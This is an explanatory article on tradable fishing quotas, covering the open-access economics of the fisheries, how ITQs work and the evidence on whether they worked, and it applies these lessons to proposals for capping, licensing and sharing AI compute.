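# Lessons from tradable fishing quotas for capping and allocating AI compute

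## What is a tradable fishing quota?

A tradable fishing quota is a right to catch a fixed share of the fish that a government allows boats to take from a stock each year. The holder can use the quota, sell it, or lease it to another boat. Its usual formal name is individual transferable quota, or ITQ. Since the late 1970s governments have introduced these quotas for many species, including herring in Iceland, clams off the eastern United States and halibut off Alaska. Several people have proposed similar limits and shares for the computing power behind advanced AI, and fisheries offer decades of evidence on what happens when a government caps something valuable and hands out rights to use it.

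### Open access and the vanishing profit

The case for quotas starts from the problems of open-access fisheries, where anyone may fish without an individual limit. The standard explanation of these problems comes from the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon, and it started with fieldwork. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a federal fisheries board hired Gordon in the summer of 1951 to survey the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, on Canada's Atlantic coast. In several fisheries, especially lobster, the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, but landings had not risen for years and the fishermen were poor.

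In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributed most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yielded no economic rent. Resource rent is the profit left after all costs, including a normal return on capital, because access to a resource is scarce. A farmer with unusually good land earns rent, but fishermen on a good fishing ground do not, because nobody can keep other boats out. Someone deciding whether to join a fishery compares the average boat's earnings with the cost of running a boat. If the earnings are higher, he joins, without considering the fish that the other boats will now miss. Boats keep arriving until the average boat only covers its costs.

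Gordon also put this into algebra. Let P be the fish population, E the fishing effort, L the total catch, C the total cost and R the profit, with catch and cost in the same units. Then

P = a − bL,  L = cEP,  C = qE,  R = L − C,

where a is the largest population the ground can hold, b measures how far catches deplete it, c is how effective a unit of effort is, and q is what a unit of effort costs. The first two equations combine to give L = acE ÷ (1 + bcE), so each extra boat adds less to the total than the one before. Profit peaks where one more unit of effort adds to the catch exactly what it costs. Under open access the fleet grows past that point until R is zero.

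An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose E boats together land 40,000 × E ÷ (E + 100) tonnes of fish a year, and running one boat for a year costs as much as 100 tonnes of fish are worth.

| Boats | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat | Total cost (in tonnes) | Profit (in tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 26,667 | 133 | 20,000 | 6,667 |
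| 300 | 30,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 0 |

The fleet's profit is highest with 100 boats. A 101st boat would land about 199 tonnes at a cost equal to the value of 100 tonnes, so its owner would profit by joining. But the fleet's total catch would rise by only about 100 tonnes, because the rest of the new boat's catch would otherwise have gone to the other boats. Boats keep joining until there are 300. The fleet then spends three times as much as it did with 100 boats, catches 50% more fish, and makes no profit.

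Parent and colleagues show that Gordon's equations had no real account of how fish populations grow, and that the biologist Milner Schaefer added one three years later. In the combined model, which textbooks call Gordon–Schaefer, enough extra fishing effort reduces the total catch.

Gordon wrote of "common property", and many later writers applied his argument to anything that people share. Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2024), in *Governing the global fisheries commons*, point out that a commons need not be open to all. Groups of users have often watched one another, punished cheating and kept outsiders away, and so avoided the ruin that the theory predicts. The argument holds where nobody can exclude newcomers, which they say is still true of 58% of the ocean.

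### Why a catch limit alone does not end the race

To protect a shrinking stock, regulators can set a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that boats may take from it in a season or year. Officials add up the landings and close the fishery when the fleet reaches the limit. This protects the fish if the count is accurate, but it does little for the fishermen, because no one owns any part of the TAC until they catch it, and each boat owner's share depends on how fast they fish.

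Suppose the TAC is 10,000 tonnes and 100 boats each land a tonne a day, so the season lasts 100 days. One owner buys a bigger engine and more gear and gets a larger share of the catch, so the others do the same. Once every boat lands two tonnes a day, the season lasts 50 days. If another 100 boats of the same power join, it lasts 25. The fleet has paid for four times the catching power and still lands 10,000 tonnes. This is called the race to fish. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith note in *Slowing the race to fish* that an industry-wide limit can even make the race worse. Gordon's logic suggests one reason, which is that a limit that lets the stock recover makes a day at sea more profitable and so draws in more boats.

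Much of this happened in the Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports that the season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing to fish in openings of two or three days. Entry was easy because halibut fishing took little special skill and owners could use almost any vessel, including open skiffs and salmon boats, once they had bought some longline (a line carrying many baited hooks). In PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut*, Arne Fuglvog, a fisherman from Petersburg, Alaska, described setting as much gear as possible in the 24 or 48 hours allowed and often failing to retrieve all of it, so lost hooks kept killing fish on the bottom. Crews went out in bad weather because they might not get another chance. Processors had to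 freeze the fish because nearly the whole year's catch came ashore at once.

In 1983 the regional fishery council proposed a three-year moratorium on new boats entering the fishery. The White House's Office of Management and Budget objected that a moratorium alone would leave the existing boats racing each other for fish, and the Secretary of Commerce rejected the proposal.

### How an ITQ works, step by step

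An ITQ divides the TAC before the season opens, so that a boat's portion no longer depends on getting there first.

Each year, scientists estimate the fish stock from surveys and catch records and advise on how much the fleet can safely take. A minister or regulator then sets the total catch limit. In New Zealand, the minister sets aside part of that limit for customary and recreational fishing and for other deaths from fishing, including illegal catches. According to the Pāua Industry Council, the body for the country's abalone fishery, the remainder is the total allowable commercial catch, and quota holders share only that part.

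The next step is multiplication. Each holder owns a percentage, and the percentage times the limit gives a weight. A holder with 2% of a 10,000-tonne TAC may land 200 tonnes this year. If the scientists find fewer fish and the minister cuts the TAC to 8,000 tonnes, the same 2% yields 160. Nobody has to renegotiate who gets what, because every holder's tonnage falls by the same fifth. In Alaska, as Kotlarov sets it out, the formula is

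IFQᵢ = QSᵢ ÷ QSP × TAC,

where QSᵢ is the number of quota share units that person i holds, QSP is the total number of units in that area, and IFQᵢ is the number of pounds the person may land. New Zealand has fixed the bottom of the fraction. Every stock there has exactly 100 million shares, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Quota Management System*, so 2% is two million shares.

The holder can then fish at any time during the season, and officials subtract each landing from the holder's account. In Alaska, an electronic ledger does this as buyers report deliveries, and if a holder lands somewhat more or less than the allowance, the difference is subtracted from or added to the following year's. A New Zealand fisherman who cannot find enough entitlement to cover a catch pays a penalty, according to *What is quota?* (2020) by the campaign group LegaSea.

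Owners can then trade their quota. Suppose the owner of one boat makes $1,000 on each tonne after paying for fuel, crew and everything else except quota, while the owner of a more efficient boat makes $3,000. The first owner leases 200 tonnes of quota to the second at $2,000 a tonne, and receives $400,000 instead of the $200,000 that fishing would have brought in. The second owner makes $600,000 from the fish and keeps an extra $200,000 after paying for the lease. The catch is still 200 tonnes, but the total profit on it rises from $200,000 to $600,000. Any price between $1,000 and $3,000 a tonne would leave both owners better off, and the price determines how they split the gain. These figures leave out the effect on the crew of the boat that stays in port.

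Owners can trade the quota share, which is the lasting percentage, or the annual entitlement, which is the tonnage that the share yields in one year. Iceland lets owners transfer either, as Iceland Responsible Fisheries' *Management approach and supplementary measures* sets out. According to Fisheries New Zealand's *Setting Catch Levels*, New Zealand gave the yearly tonnage its own legal form, the annual catch entitlement, in 2001. People may trade it at any time in the fishing year. The lease in the example above transferred only the entitlement, so the first owner still holds the 2% share and will get a new tonnage next season.

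A quota share costs more than a one-year lease because it entitles its owner to fish every year. If a tonne leases for $2,000 a year, and buyers expect that price to hold and want a 10% return, they will offer about $20,000 for the share that provides it. They also take on the risk of a cut in the total allowable catch (TAC), whereas someone who leases can choose not to lease again after the season ends.

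### ITQs and other catch shares

ITQs are one kind of catch share, a scheme that assigns parts of the TAC to persons, cooperatives or communities. "Catch share" has no official definition in the United States, as *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) points out, and American rules mostly use the term "individual fishing quota" for what other countries call an ITQ. In New England's cod and flounder fishery, the regulator divides the limit among "sectors", groups of permit holders who decide among themselves who catches what. In western Alaska, the government reserves part of the catch, ten percent or more for most stocks, for 65 small, mainly Alaska Native villages near the Bering Sea coast. Six non-profit corporations manage this quota for the villages and earn much of their money by leasing it to commercial fishing companies.

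These schemes all decide in advance how to divide the catch. They differ in who holds the right to a share and how freely the holder can transfer it, and much of the argument over quotas has been about those two things.

### From a tentative suggestion to Alaska

The economist Francis Christy, of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, proposed the idea in a short paper, *Fisherman quotas* (Christy 1973), subtitled "a tentative suggestion for domestic management". Two years later, his *Controlling Waste in Fisheries* compared quotas with the alternatives. Licences were politically the easiest to introduce, but limiting the number of boats would push owners into larger boats with bigger engines. Taxes on fishing could work in principle but would be very hard to impose on an industry already in trouble. Quotas that could be leased or sold would let fishermen choose how to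 fish and be paid if they wanted to leave. Christy expected the main difficulty with quotas to be the first allocation, and thought they would be unfair to the public unless the government took back part of the rent through taxes or fees.

Iceland's early steps toward tradable quotas came partly from boat owners. In the 1970s its herring boats had individual quotas that they were not supposed to trade, but owners traded them anyway. The industry asked for transfers to be made legal, and the Ministry of Fisheries agreed in 1979, according to an account published by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. Quotas for bottom-dwelling fish followed in 1984, after a sharp fall in the stock. The bill got 11 of the 20 votes in the upper chamber of parliament, the fewest that could pass it, according to another FAO account. For several years owners could choose limits on fishing effort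 instead of quotas. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary proceedings, a witness recalled boats leaving the quota system and returning with new shares. A 1990 law removed the option of effort limits and put most of the fleet under a single system of individual transferable quotas (ITQs).

New Zealand adopted quotas in October 1986 after two years of planning and with wide industry support, according to *A new system* in Te Ara, the country's national encyclopedia. The first American scheme came in 1990 and covered surf clams and ocean quahogs, two kinds of clam dug off the Mid-Atlantic coast. Quota there consists of physical tags, each of which permits its holder to land a set amount.

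Alaska took longer, and its halibut and sablefish programme began in 1995 after 14 years of deliberation, by Spiegel and colleagues' count. The regional council had approved it in 1991 by only seven votes to four, and opponents called it a giveaway of a public resource. Kotlarov says the mood among fishermen changed mainly because Canada gave its halibut boats individual quotas, and Canadian fishermen, freed from the short season, began to get much better prices for their fish.

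Costello (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, found that 121 fisheries used some form of ITQ by 2003, only about 1% of the 11,135 in the data, and that adoption was speeding up. Spiegel and colleagues count 17 catch share programmes in the United States in 2026. The evidence on whether these schemes have met their designers' aims is better for some aims than for others.

### Compute

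Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. They often measure a mixed stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Compute can be compared with fish because developers want more of it than there is, officials could in principle count it, and a few companies own a large part of the best hardware. Quota shares would also be calculated the same way. If a government capped a country's AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents, a 2% share would be 200,000 of them, and it would fall to 160,000 if the cap fell to 8 million.

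## What has been proposed for AI compute?

People who want governments to manage compute have proposed caps, licences and wide ownership. A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute that developers may build, own or use, either in total or for each model. A compute licence is government permission to train or run models above some threshold. Wide ownership would give every citizen a share of computing capacity, or of the income from it, and would not have to limit compute. Only a few of these proposals would create anything like a tradable fishing quota.

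### Caps on each model

The simplest cap applies to each model separately. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that no developer use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, wants to stop companies from building AI that can replace people at almost everything, while still allowing powerful tools that people control. He would write the limits into national laws and international agreements.

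In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty on the same principle, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute, and its members would negotiate to create an international agency to enforce the ban. Advocates of stricter agreements want to hold back superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, until developers can build it safely. They accept that people would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would bear large costs.

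Limits like these restrict the compute used to train each model, not the world's total, despite the phrase "global compute cap". A company could train ten models at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and so could its rivals. Nobody receives a share, so there is nothing to sell and no money for a government to collect. The nearest equivalent in a fishery would be a limit on the size of boats, with no limit on the number of boats or how much they catch.

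### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, borrow their design from pollution markets, in which a government issues a limited number of permits and companies trade them. They want to reduce the electricity that AI uses and help smaller companies compete with the largest ones. Their scheme covers only inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests. They leave out training because they think a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and damage research.

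The exemption is large. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year on inference, and that training one of the most advanced models takes nearly as much.

A government body would give allowances free of charge to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding what they hold. Company i would receive

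Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses for inference, and B is a benchmark for how many watts a unit of computing should need. Cᵢ is an "assistance factor", which can be 1 for everyone. The government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

Suppose the benchmark is one watt per unit of computing, the assistance factor is 1, and two companies each run 1,000 units. Each receives 1,000 watts of allowances. The company with better chips needs 0.8 watts a unit, so it uses 800 watts and can sell 200 watts of allowances. The other needs 1.2 watts a unit, so it has to buy 200. Efficient companies earn money by selling allowances to wasteful ones, which is what Bornstein and Bedi want.

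However, the formula does not cap the total. If both companies double their computing, their output rises to 2,000 units each and their allowances double too. The government might average output over two years, as the European Union does in its carbon market, but this would only delay the increase. In a fishery, by contrast, a boat with 2% of the TAC does not get a larger quota by fishing more.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall as a result, but the fall in total FLOP does not follow from their equations. A company may use Fᵢ = Aᵢ ÷ Eᵢ FLOP, where Eᵢ is the number of watts its own chips need per FLOP. If the benchmark halves and the company's chips become twice as efficient, the two changes cancel out and the company may use as many FLOP as before.

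They also offer a proof that companies would use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance and pays a cost a for each FLOP. The number k sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. Without the scheme, the company does best by using

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)).

If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, the best choice becomes

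x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the scheme. If b is also 0.01, it uses about 7.1.

The second formula does not include the size of the company's allowance, so a company with an allowance of 50 units and one with 5 would both use 7.1. The first would sell its surplus, and the second would buy what it lacked. The price causes the whole reduction, as a tax on each FLOP would, and Bornstein and Bedi assume the price instead of deriving it from the number of allowances. In a real market, allowances have a price only if they are scarce. If the government issued more whenever companies used more, the price could fall towards zero, and companies would then have no reason to cut back.

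Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, which reward companies for beating a baseline and let total emissions keep growing. Their own scheme is closer to a credit programme. To turn it into a quota system, a government would have to fix the total number of allowances and give each company a share. The benefit to small developers is also doubtful, because a start-up or university below the FLOP threshold would receive no allowances to sell.

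### Permits for risky training runs

Joel Christoph's 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes something closer to a TAC. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of what a model can do to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits, counted in units of compute, which the regulator would auction. The proceeds would fund audits, testing facilities and other public goods in countries that lack them.

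The number of permits a developer needs would depend on safety as well as compute. Independent evaluators would examine its safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier on the compute that needs permits. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.8 and need permits for 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while one with weak safeguards might have a multiplier of 1.5 and need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Spending on safety would therefore reduce what a developer pays for permits.

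The multiplier also makes the cap less firm. If the regulator issued permits for 10²⁸ FLOP and every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, developers could use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total. Christoph leaves open whether the regulator should issue fewer permits as safety scores improve or accept more computing in return for better safeguards.

Christoph also warns that developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private companies. The European carbon market began badly because regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions from the industries it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph takes this as evidence that a flawed market can be worth starting, although it also means that early permit holders may face a much tighter limit later.

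### Auctioned permits and a Citizen's Dividend

*AI 2040* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, contains the most ambitious of the permit schemes. It is a year-by-year story about the group's recommended policy, "Plan A". In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence and to publish their AI research, and developers do not build superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

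The agreement covers robots as well as compute, because AI that can do most human work would let robots in factories build more robots and chips. Countries confine this industry to special economic zones, which foreign inspectors can monitor, and limit how fast their total production of robots and compute can grow. In 2032, the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Permits are so scarce that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

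80,000 Hours describes the plan's cap as letting production double each year, but the plan's own wording allows robot and compute production to grow fourfold each year. Over three years, production would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second. The two figures may describe different things, because the 80,000 Hours summary also says the whole economy could double each year, and an economy can grow more slowly than its fastest-growing industry. The fourfold figure is the one to use for compute.

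Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the scheme as one in which governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as giving the "majority" of the permit fees to all American adults, starting at $45,000 a person in 2032. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives different amounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where the dividend begins at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. He says the government ties the dividend to compute because most other goods become so cheap.

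The 2032 figure is roughly consistent with the rest of the story. If the American government sold permits for all 80 million robots in one year at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, enough to cover the roughly $12 trillion cost of paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults. The dividend therefore depends on permits staying expensive. If the government relaxed the limit, the permit price could fall and the payments could shrink.

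The countries would also have to divide the limit among themselves before any auction. Dividing it by population would reduce China's lead in robots, while dividing it by existing robot numbers would preserve that lead. Fishing nations and boat owners have faced the same choice between equal shares and grandfathering, which means giving out free quota in proportion to past use.

Plan A also includes a way to reverse the growth. If the agreement collapses, a country's rival can destroy the data centres that the country has built since the agreement began, either through built-in kill switches or because the data centres are in other countries. Ordinary consumer chips would mostly stay outside the cap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a cap-and-trade scheme for them, or a redesign that makes them unsuitable for training AI, would be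 considered only if production were on course to reach about twice its current level.

Kokotajlo has also suggested a smaller first step that the United States could take alone, limiting how companies divide their compute. A company might have to use 80% of it to serve customers and could use only 20% for research and development. Bornstein and Bedi propose nearly the reverse. They would limit the compute that serves customers and leave the rest alone. The proposals differ because Kokotajlo fears that AI companies will use their models to build much stronger ones very quickly, while Bornstein and Bedi worry about electricity and competition.

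### Licences and limits on ability

The heads of the leading AI companies have proposed controls on the models themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law that would require developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run that it judged too risky. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei opposes a general pause.

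Amodei's outline would work like a licence, but officials would judge a model's danger as well as count the compute behind it. The government would not fix the number of companies that could win approval, and companies could not sell their approvals. Approval would still be valuable if the conditions cost so much to meet that only a few companies could do so. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made roughly this complaint when he called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

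In the same month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Plan A has a similar rule, but the American and Chinese governments set the limit and raise it together.

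Limiting a model's ability requires a way to measure that ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so the companies could agree not to go below a certain figure.

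Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Their models could then become more capable without exceeding the limit. Francis Christy raised the same objection to limiting the number of fishing boats.

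### A share for everyone

Altman also proposed the best-known scheme for giving people compute directly. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, he suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity. People could use their share, sell it, or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

The value of a slice would depend on how much compute there was. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example, and reserved a tenth of them for its 340 million people, each person would get about 26 hours of one chip's time a year, worth about $50 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Under Plan A's limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents, a tenth would give each person about one and a half chips running all year. The proposal makes more sense in a future with far more compute than now.

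Altman's description also left open what people would own. They might receive a lasting percentage, like a quota share, or a new allotment each year, like an annual entitlement. People could sell one year's allotment and still get another the next year, but selling a lasting percentage would leave them with nothing.

Altman has since spoken more broadly of "collective ownership". According to *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026), he published a blueprint in April 2026 for a nationally managed fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the economic growth AI brings. The blueprint would also shift taxes from wages to capital gains, on the reasoning that machines will be doing most of the work. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a public fund through which Americans would share in the wealth from AI. These funds would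 distribute money or financial assets and would not require a cap on compute.

Economists and campaigners use the term universal basic capital for giving every citizen an ownership stake in assets that earn income. The case for it depends on whether people could rely on other kinds of support. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* distinguishes redistribution schemes by what would keep the payments going once AI can do nearly all work and most people's labour earns little. Under ordinary taxation, each rich person keeps paying because the others fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats or stops supporting it. Payments could also continue without any law, in what Epoch AI calls a "philanthropic equilibrium". The owners of the robots would cooperate only with owners who made a yearly gift to the rest of the population, so each would give to keep the others' cooperation.

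Both arrangements depend on how wealthy people treat one another, and Epoch AI finds it understandable that someone would want a stronger guarantee. Universal basic capital might provide one, because people would own the assets and not rely on others to keep paying. However, owners can usually sell their assets, so wide ownership might not last. Plan A's dividend is more like ordinary taxation, since people receive it only while the government keeps selling permits and sharing the money.

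The table sets out the terms of the main proposals.

| Proposal | What is limited or shared | Who sets the limit | Who gets the first rights | Can holders sell? | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre; Miotti and Wasil | Compute for each model | Governments, by law or treaty | Nobody | No | No payments |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference | A government body | Large users, free, in proportion to output | Yes | To companies with spare allowances |
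| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training, adjusted for risk | A regulator | Buyers at auction | Yes | Audits and public goods in countries that lack them |
| Plan A | Growth in robots and compute | Governments, by treaty | Buyers at auction | Yes | Mostly to citizens |
| Amodei | Risky training and use of new models | Government | Companies that meet the conditions | No | No payments |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds human ability | AI companies, by agreement | Nobody | No | No payments |
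| Universal basic compute | A slice of computing capacity | Not specified | Everyone | Yes | To people who sell their slice |
| OpenAI's national fund | A stake in growth from AI | No limit | Every American | Not specified | To citizens |

### What is law in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. No country caps its total compute, auctions permits to use it, or gives every citizen a share of it. Some governments allocate chips and data-centre capacity that they own or subsidise, but not as shares of a national limit.

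Several laws already use compute to decide which developers must report to the authorities, but they do not limit how much compute a developer can use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has studied when developers should notify the Commission and how officials could verify the compute they declare. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

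The existing rule closest to a compute licence is an American export control. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The rule restricts who may use the chips but does not limit the number of chips American companies may buy for themselves.

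## Did catch limits and individual shares work?

In several large statistical studies, quota fisheries have generally done better than others. The total catch limit seems to provide most of the protection for the fish, while individual shares slow the fishing down and make it more profitable. This distinction matters for compute because some proposals would set limits without allocating shares, and others would hand out tradable allowances without fixing the total.

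### Did quota fisheries collapse less often?

The best-known study is by Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham, who followed 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the 121 fisheries with ITQs were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

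That comparison could mislead, because governments had introduced ITQs mainly in a few places, such as Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska, and may have chosen fisheries that were already in better condition. A simple regression suggested that an ITQ cut the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. Costello and his co-authors then used propensity score matching, which involves estimating each fishery's odds of adopting an ITQ from facts such as its ecosystem, then comparing adopters with non-adopters that had similar odds. The estimated effect shrank to about 7 points, whether they matched fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species.

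Some of that gap may predate the quotas, so the yearly trend is more informative. Among fisheries without ITQs, the proportion that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year. ITQs offset roughly that much each year, so the risk stopped rising. Costello calculated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003. This assumes that quotas would have worked as well in countries with weak fisheries agencies as they did in Iceland or New Zealand.

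Catch is also a rough guide to how many fish are left. If a regulator cuts a limit from 50,000 tonnes to 4,000 to let a stock recover, the fishery counts as collapsed even while its fish are multiplying. Catches can also fall because people stop buying the species. Costello agreed that stock size would be a better measure, but nobody had a worldwide database of it. *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?* (2012) adds that governments often improved catch reporting when they introduced ITQs, which might explain why recorded catches held up. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (2010), Costello, Lynham and colleagues acknowledged that later research had both supported and challenged their result.

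*Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) is the most thorough re-examination. It uses catch records for more than 7,000 fish stocks, about 4% of which came under some kind of quota system, tradable or not. The fisheries that adopted quotas were unusual. In 2005, they were typically in countries with nearly three times the income per person of the others and much stronger legal protection of property. Only 10% of them involved species that migrate long distances, compared with 26% of the rest. Their risk of collapse had also been falling relative to other fisheries before the quotas began.

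Before adjustment for these differences, quotas appeared to cut the probability of collapse by 10 percentage points. After Isaksen and Richter adjusted for income, population growth, the state of other stocks in the same waters and several other factors, the estimated reduction was 7 points. They found little effect in the first decade, then reductions of 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26. The last figure is based on the few programmes that had run for 26 years by 2006.

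Isaksen and Richter also tried to allow for differences they could not measure. They used the number of tradable permit schemes that a country's five nearest countries had for things like forests, water and pollution. These schemes may reflect a regional preference for this kind of policy, which would make the country more likely to adopt fishing quotas, but they should not themselves affect its fish. With this method, quotas reduced the probability of collapse by 13 to 15 percentage points in two versions of the analysis. In the other two, the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and one of them suggested more collapses.

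For new collapses alone, all four versions of the analysis showed a lower risk under quotas, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The size of that effect is hard to take literally, since only about 3% of stocks collapsed in a typical year, but its direction is more believable.

Neither study separates the effect of individual shares from the effect of the catch limit. Fisheries with ITQs nearly always have a TAC as well, while those without ITQs included some with a TAC, some with other rules and some open to anyone. An ITQ fishery could therefore do better just because its total catch was limited.

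### What the total limit does

Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, came closer to separating the two. They collected data on 345 stocks from 2000 to 2004 and grouped them by how officials controlled fishing. For each stock, they compared the fraction of the fish that boats caught each year with the target fraction that scientists or managers had set. They called over-exploitation "major" if boats took more than one and a half times the target fraction.

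| How officials controlled fishing | Stocks with major over-exploitation |
|---|---|
| Total limit, with catch shares covering more than 75% of the catch | 9% |
| Total limit, with catch shares covering 25–75% of the catch | 17% |
| Total limit, with few or no catch shares | 13% |
| Limits on effort, such as days at sea, or on fish size | 41% |

Fisheries with a total catch limit did far better than those without one. Dividing the limit into shares is associated with a much smaller improvement, from 13% to 9%, and fisheries with partial shares did worse than those with almost no shares.

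The types of control are hard to compare because most regions relied on one kind. New Zealand used catch shares almost exclusively. Alaska mostly had total limits without shares, and its stocks were in good condition, while many European stocks under total limits were overfished. Region explained more of the variation than any other factor Melnychuk and colleagues examined. After they adjusted for it, major over-exploitation was still more common under effort limits than under full catch shares. Fisheries with only a total limit fell in between.

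They found no effect of total limits or catch shares on the size of the fish stocks. Isaksen and Richter got a similar result for the few fisheries with stock size data. The pattern resembled the one in their catch data but was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

*Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* (Essington, 2010) suggests why stocks might not grow under catch shares. Essington compared each of 15 catch share programmes in the United States and Canada with its own past, with a similar fishery that had no shares, or with both. Eight of the programmes had explicit targets for stock size, and in five of those the stock was already above the target before the shares began. Afterwards the average stock fell from 23% above its target to 3% above. Managers usually aim for the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch,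 so a stock above that size can shrink without falling below the target. Depleted fisheries stood to gain most from protection, and Isaksen and Richter cite later work by Costello and Corbett Grainger in which ITQs helped overfished stocks but made no difference to healthy ones.

Essington's fisheries became steadier. The year-to-year variance in landings fell by 62%, and the gap between the catch and the limit also became much more consistent. Average landings and average stock sizes barely changed. The only average that clearly improved was the proportion of the target fish that crews threw back, which fell by about 30%, though only three fisheries had data on it. Steadier catches make it easier for scientists to advise on next year's limit, so shares may help the limit to work, but they cannot correct a limit that is too high. In a summary of this research, Pew Charitable Trusts (2014),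 an American non-profit, warned that catch shares alone do not prevent overfishing when officials set limits above what scientists recommend.

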